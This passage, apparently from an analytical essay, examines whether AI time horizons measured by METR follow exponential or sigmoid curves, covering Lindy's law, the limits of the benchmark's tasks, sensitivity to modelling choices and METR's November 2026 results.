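| Measured, Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours |

The sigmoid's prediction was too low by a factor of almost four, and METR's original exponential, with a seven-month doubling time, was hardly any closer. The two curves implied nearly the same horizon over those twelve months, so the result is evidence against both. The exponential with an 89-day doubling time came closest, but METR estimated that rate in January 2026 from data that already covered part of the rise, since it included Opus 4.5.

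Two adjustments narrow the gap between the sigmoid's ceiling and Opus 4.6's measured horizon. The newer suite gives higher horizons for recent models, and raising the ceiling by 55%, the largest upward revision in METR's table, puts it at a little over five hours. The Opus 4.6 measurement is also uncertain by about a factor of two, which puts its low end near six hours. That is still above the ceiling, but no longer by a wide margin.

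The paper later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML under a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The preprint had already used the subtitle as its page header. The new abstract repeats the old one almost word for word, including the claim that the inflection point has passed, but adds a call for more rigorous evaluation of AI forecasts and better academic discussion. An obvious first step would be to commit to a curve, publish its predictions for the next few models, and score them afterwards in a unit agreed beforehand.

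### Stacked sigmoids and the case for a later plateau

The two-part model is a more interesting argument for a plateau than the single sigmoid. It explains how progress could look exponential for years even if each technique behind it levels off. Airspeed records are an older example. Turbojets replaced propellers, and later types of engine took over as each reached its limits. The record kept rising until nobody had enough reason to pay for the next type.

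Ge and colleagues prove a simplified version of the idea. They multiply k logistic curves whose midpoints are evenly spaced, at times α, 2α and so on up to kα:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here σ is the standard logistic function and x is time. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the growth rate of f is roughly the number of curves that haven't yet reached their midpoints. With three curves, the rate starts at 3, drops to 2 and then to 1 as the techniques mature, and falls to about zero after the last midpoint.

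In METR's data, the doubling time has instead become shorter. The fitted two-part model avoids this problem by including a 1 in the factor 1 + γ₂·r. When reasoning ability, r, is near zero, the factor is close to 1 and has little effect. Later it adds its own burst of growth. A succession of such bursts can closely imitate an exponential. If each new technique eventually multiplies the horizon by eight and one arrives every 21 months, the horizon doubles every seven months on average. The chart would look much the same whether another technique was on its way or the final one had just arrived.

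The best defence of the paper is its argument that an exponential forecast is in effect a prediction that breakthroughs will keep coming. Ge and colleagues consider that a reasonable extrapolation from the past decade but not a guarantee. The failure of the single sigmoid doesn't refute them, because the two-part fit put the midpoint of reasoning four months after Opus 4.6 came out.

This defence is hard to test, because whenever growth continues, someone can credit a new breakthrough after the fact. To make it testable, its proponents would have to specify in advance which technique is about to run out, and why. *METR Time Horizons* comes closer to doing so. It puts recent growth in horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and forecasts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. A company can quickly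 multiply its spending on a small item, but once that item is a large part of the budget, spending on it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. This reasoning implies a return to slower exponential growth rather than a plateau.

### Lindy's law

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a reply on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander grants that every exponential must eventually flatten, but objects to the assumption that it will do so just when someone is analysing it. The Pennsylvania paper is first on his list of earlier mistakes of this kind, which also includes official projections of solar power that repeatedly showed growth levelling off while it continued at the same rate.

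For a process that nobody understands, he proposes Lindy's law as the default: a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The reasoning is that the present moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the trend's life. The chance that a trend of age T continues for at least s more years is then

T / (T + s)

Alexander dates the era of scaling from 2019, which made the trend seven years old in 2026. The chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The chance is 12.5% for one year and 50% for seven. (He speaks of a trend lasting as long again "on average", but this has to mean the median, since the formula gives an infinite mean.)

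The probability depends heavily on the date from which the trend's age is counted. Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, which METR's doubling times suggest was around 2024. The trend was then about two years old, and the chance of another change within two years is 1 − 2/4, or 50%. That change could be a further acceleration or a slowdown. The 22% is therefore right for the general growth of AI ability since 2019, but not for the recent fast pace that most extrapolations rely on.

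The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People argue about whether a trend can continue once it has become impressive or expensive, and that may happen late in its life more often than early. Alexander offers the rule only for cases of complete ignorance, and says it's better to understand the process. He reports that forecasters who study data centres and algorithms expect the current rate of scaling to be possible for a few more years. It is fair of him to ask sceptics for either a model of what will stop the growth or a reason to expect it to end sooner than the default. The two-part model is an attempt at such a model, but its plateau date comes from a curve fit, not from anything known about reasoning methods.

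### Where the tasks run out

The time horizon has no upper limit, but measuring it still depends on a limited set of tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and METR has human times for only five of them. None takes longer than 30 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker on 8 May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

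For example, suppose all 31 long tasks take 12 hours and β in the formula is 0.6. A model with a horizon of 16 hours should complete about 17 of them, and a model with a horizon of 32 hours about 20. If each task counts as a single pass or fail, the sampling error on those totals is almost 3. Doubling the horizon therefore adds barely more completed tasks than the sampling error, and one or two faulty tasks could hide the difference. Any benchmark loses information in this way near its ceiling, but on a chart in hours the loss appears as a wide error bar instead of a flat line.

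In March 2026 METR published a note by Alexander Barry on how far the horizons depend on modelling choices. It explains the correction that lowered Opus 4.6's figure. The fitting program had included a penalty on β that made all the curves slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, and removing the penalty reduced recent horizons by up to 20%. Barry then tried several other reasonable choices:

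| Choice | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, giving the model credit for easy tasks that it failed paradoxically lowers its horizon. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower. With few long tasks to constrain the other end, the shallower curve reaches 50% at a much longer task length, so performance on one-minute tasks affects the estimate of ability on twelve-hour ones.

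The adjustment for task lengths deals with errors in the recorded lengths. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the values estimated without timing are within a factor of four. The tasks recorded as longest are likely to include many whose lengths are too high by chance, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Barry stresses that the size of this effect is very uncertain. He considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of error than any modelling choice, and it often adds a factor of two in each direction.

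Errors in the human task times affect the growth rate much less than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to account for uncertainty in those times. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If all horizons are too high by the same factor, the line on a logarithmic chart shifts but keeps the same slope.

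That is reassuring about the average pace, but less so about the dispute between exponential and sigmoid fits, which depends on whether the last few points bend away from the line. Several of Barry's adjustments lower the estimates for the newest models much more than those for older ones, so the errors don't cancel out. ErnestScribbler also points out that if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, their times would understate how long those tasks are. This bias could change the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler asks METR for the data to test for it.

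Adding longer tasks would extend the range of horizons that can be measured, but the relationship between task length and difficulty may not stay the same. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI systems. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. They see no reason to expect a regular relationship between length and difficulty beyond 30 hours. If difficulty rose slowly with length there, the horizon would rise sharply even if ability grew at its usual pace. If difficulty rose quickly, the horizon would seem to level off, and the chart would show a sigmoid even if AI progress had not slowed.

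The same limit applied to the two-part fit, which placed the midpoint of its reasoning curve on 6 June 2026, four weeks after METR's warning. By the time anyone could check for the predicted slowdown, the leading models had reached the range where the suite could no longer measure it.

### METR's results of November 2026

METR published a new assessment on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities that matter for AI research as improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review report, says the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, more than a year after the inflection point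 of the single sigmoid.

Results were weaker on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A program can't easily check this kind of work, which makes it harder to train models to do it. The original suite consisted almost entirely of checkable tasks, so the exponential fitted to it has always described progress on that type of work.

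According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, a separate METR report of 5 November found that Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This figure comes from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. If that is right, growth has a source that neither part of the Pennsylvania model includes.

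In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI has released about research tasks inside the company. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a program has to be able to mark them. METR says much the same about its own suite, and has found that scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. The OpenAI data cover one company for four months, about the time METR's horizon would be expected to take to double. They show that a horizon measured on tidy tasks can't simply be read as the length of real projects an AI system can take over, but four months is too short to tell whether progress on those projects follows a slower exponential or has begun to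 level off.
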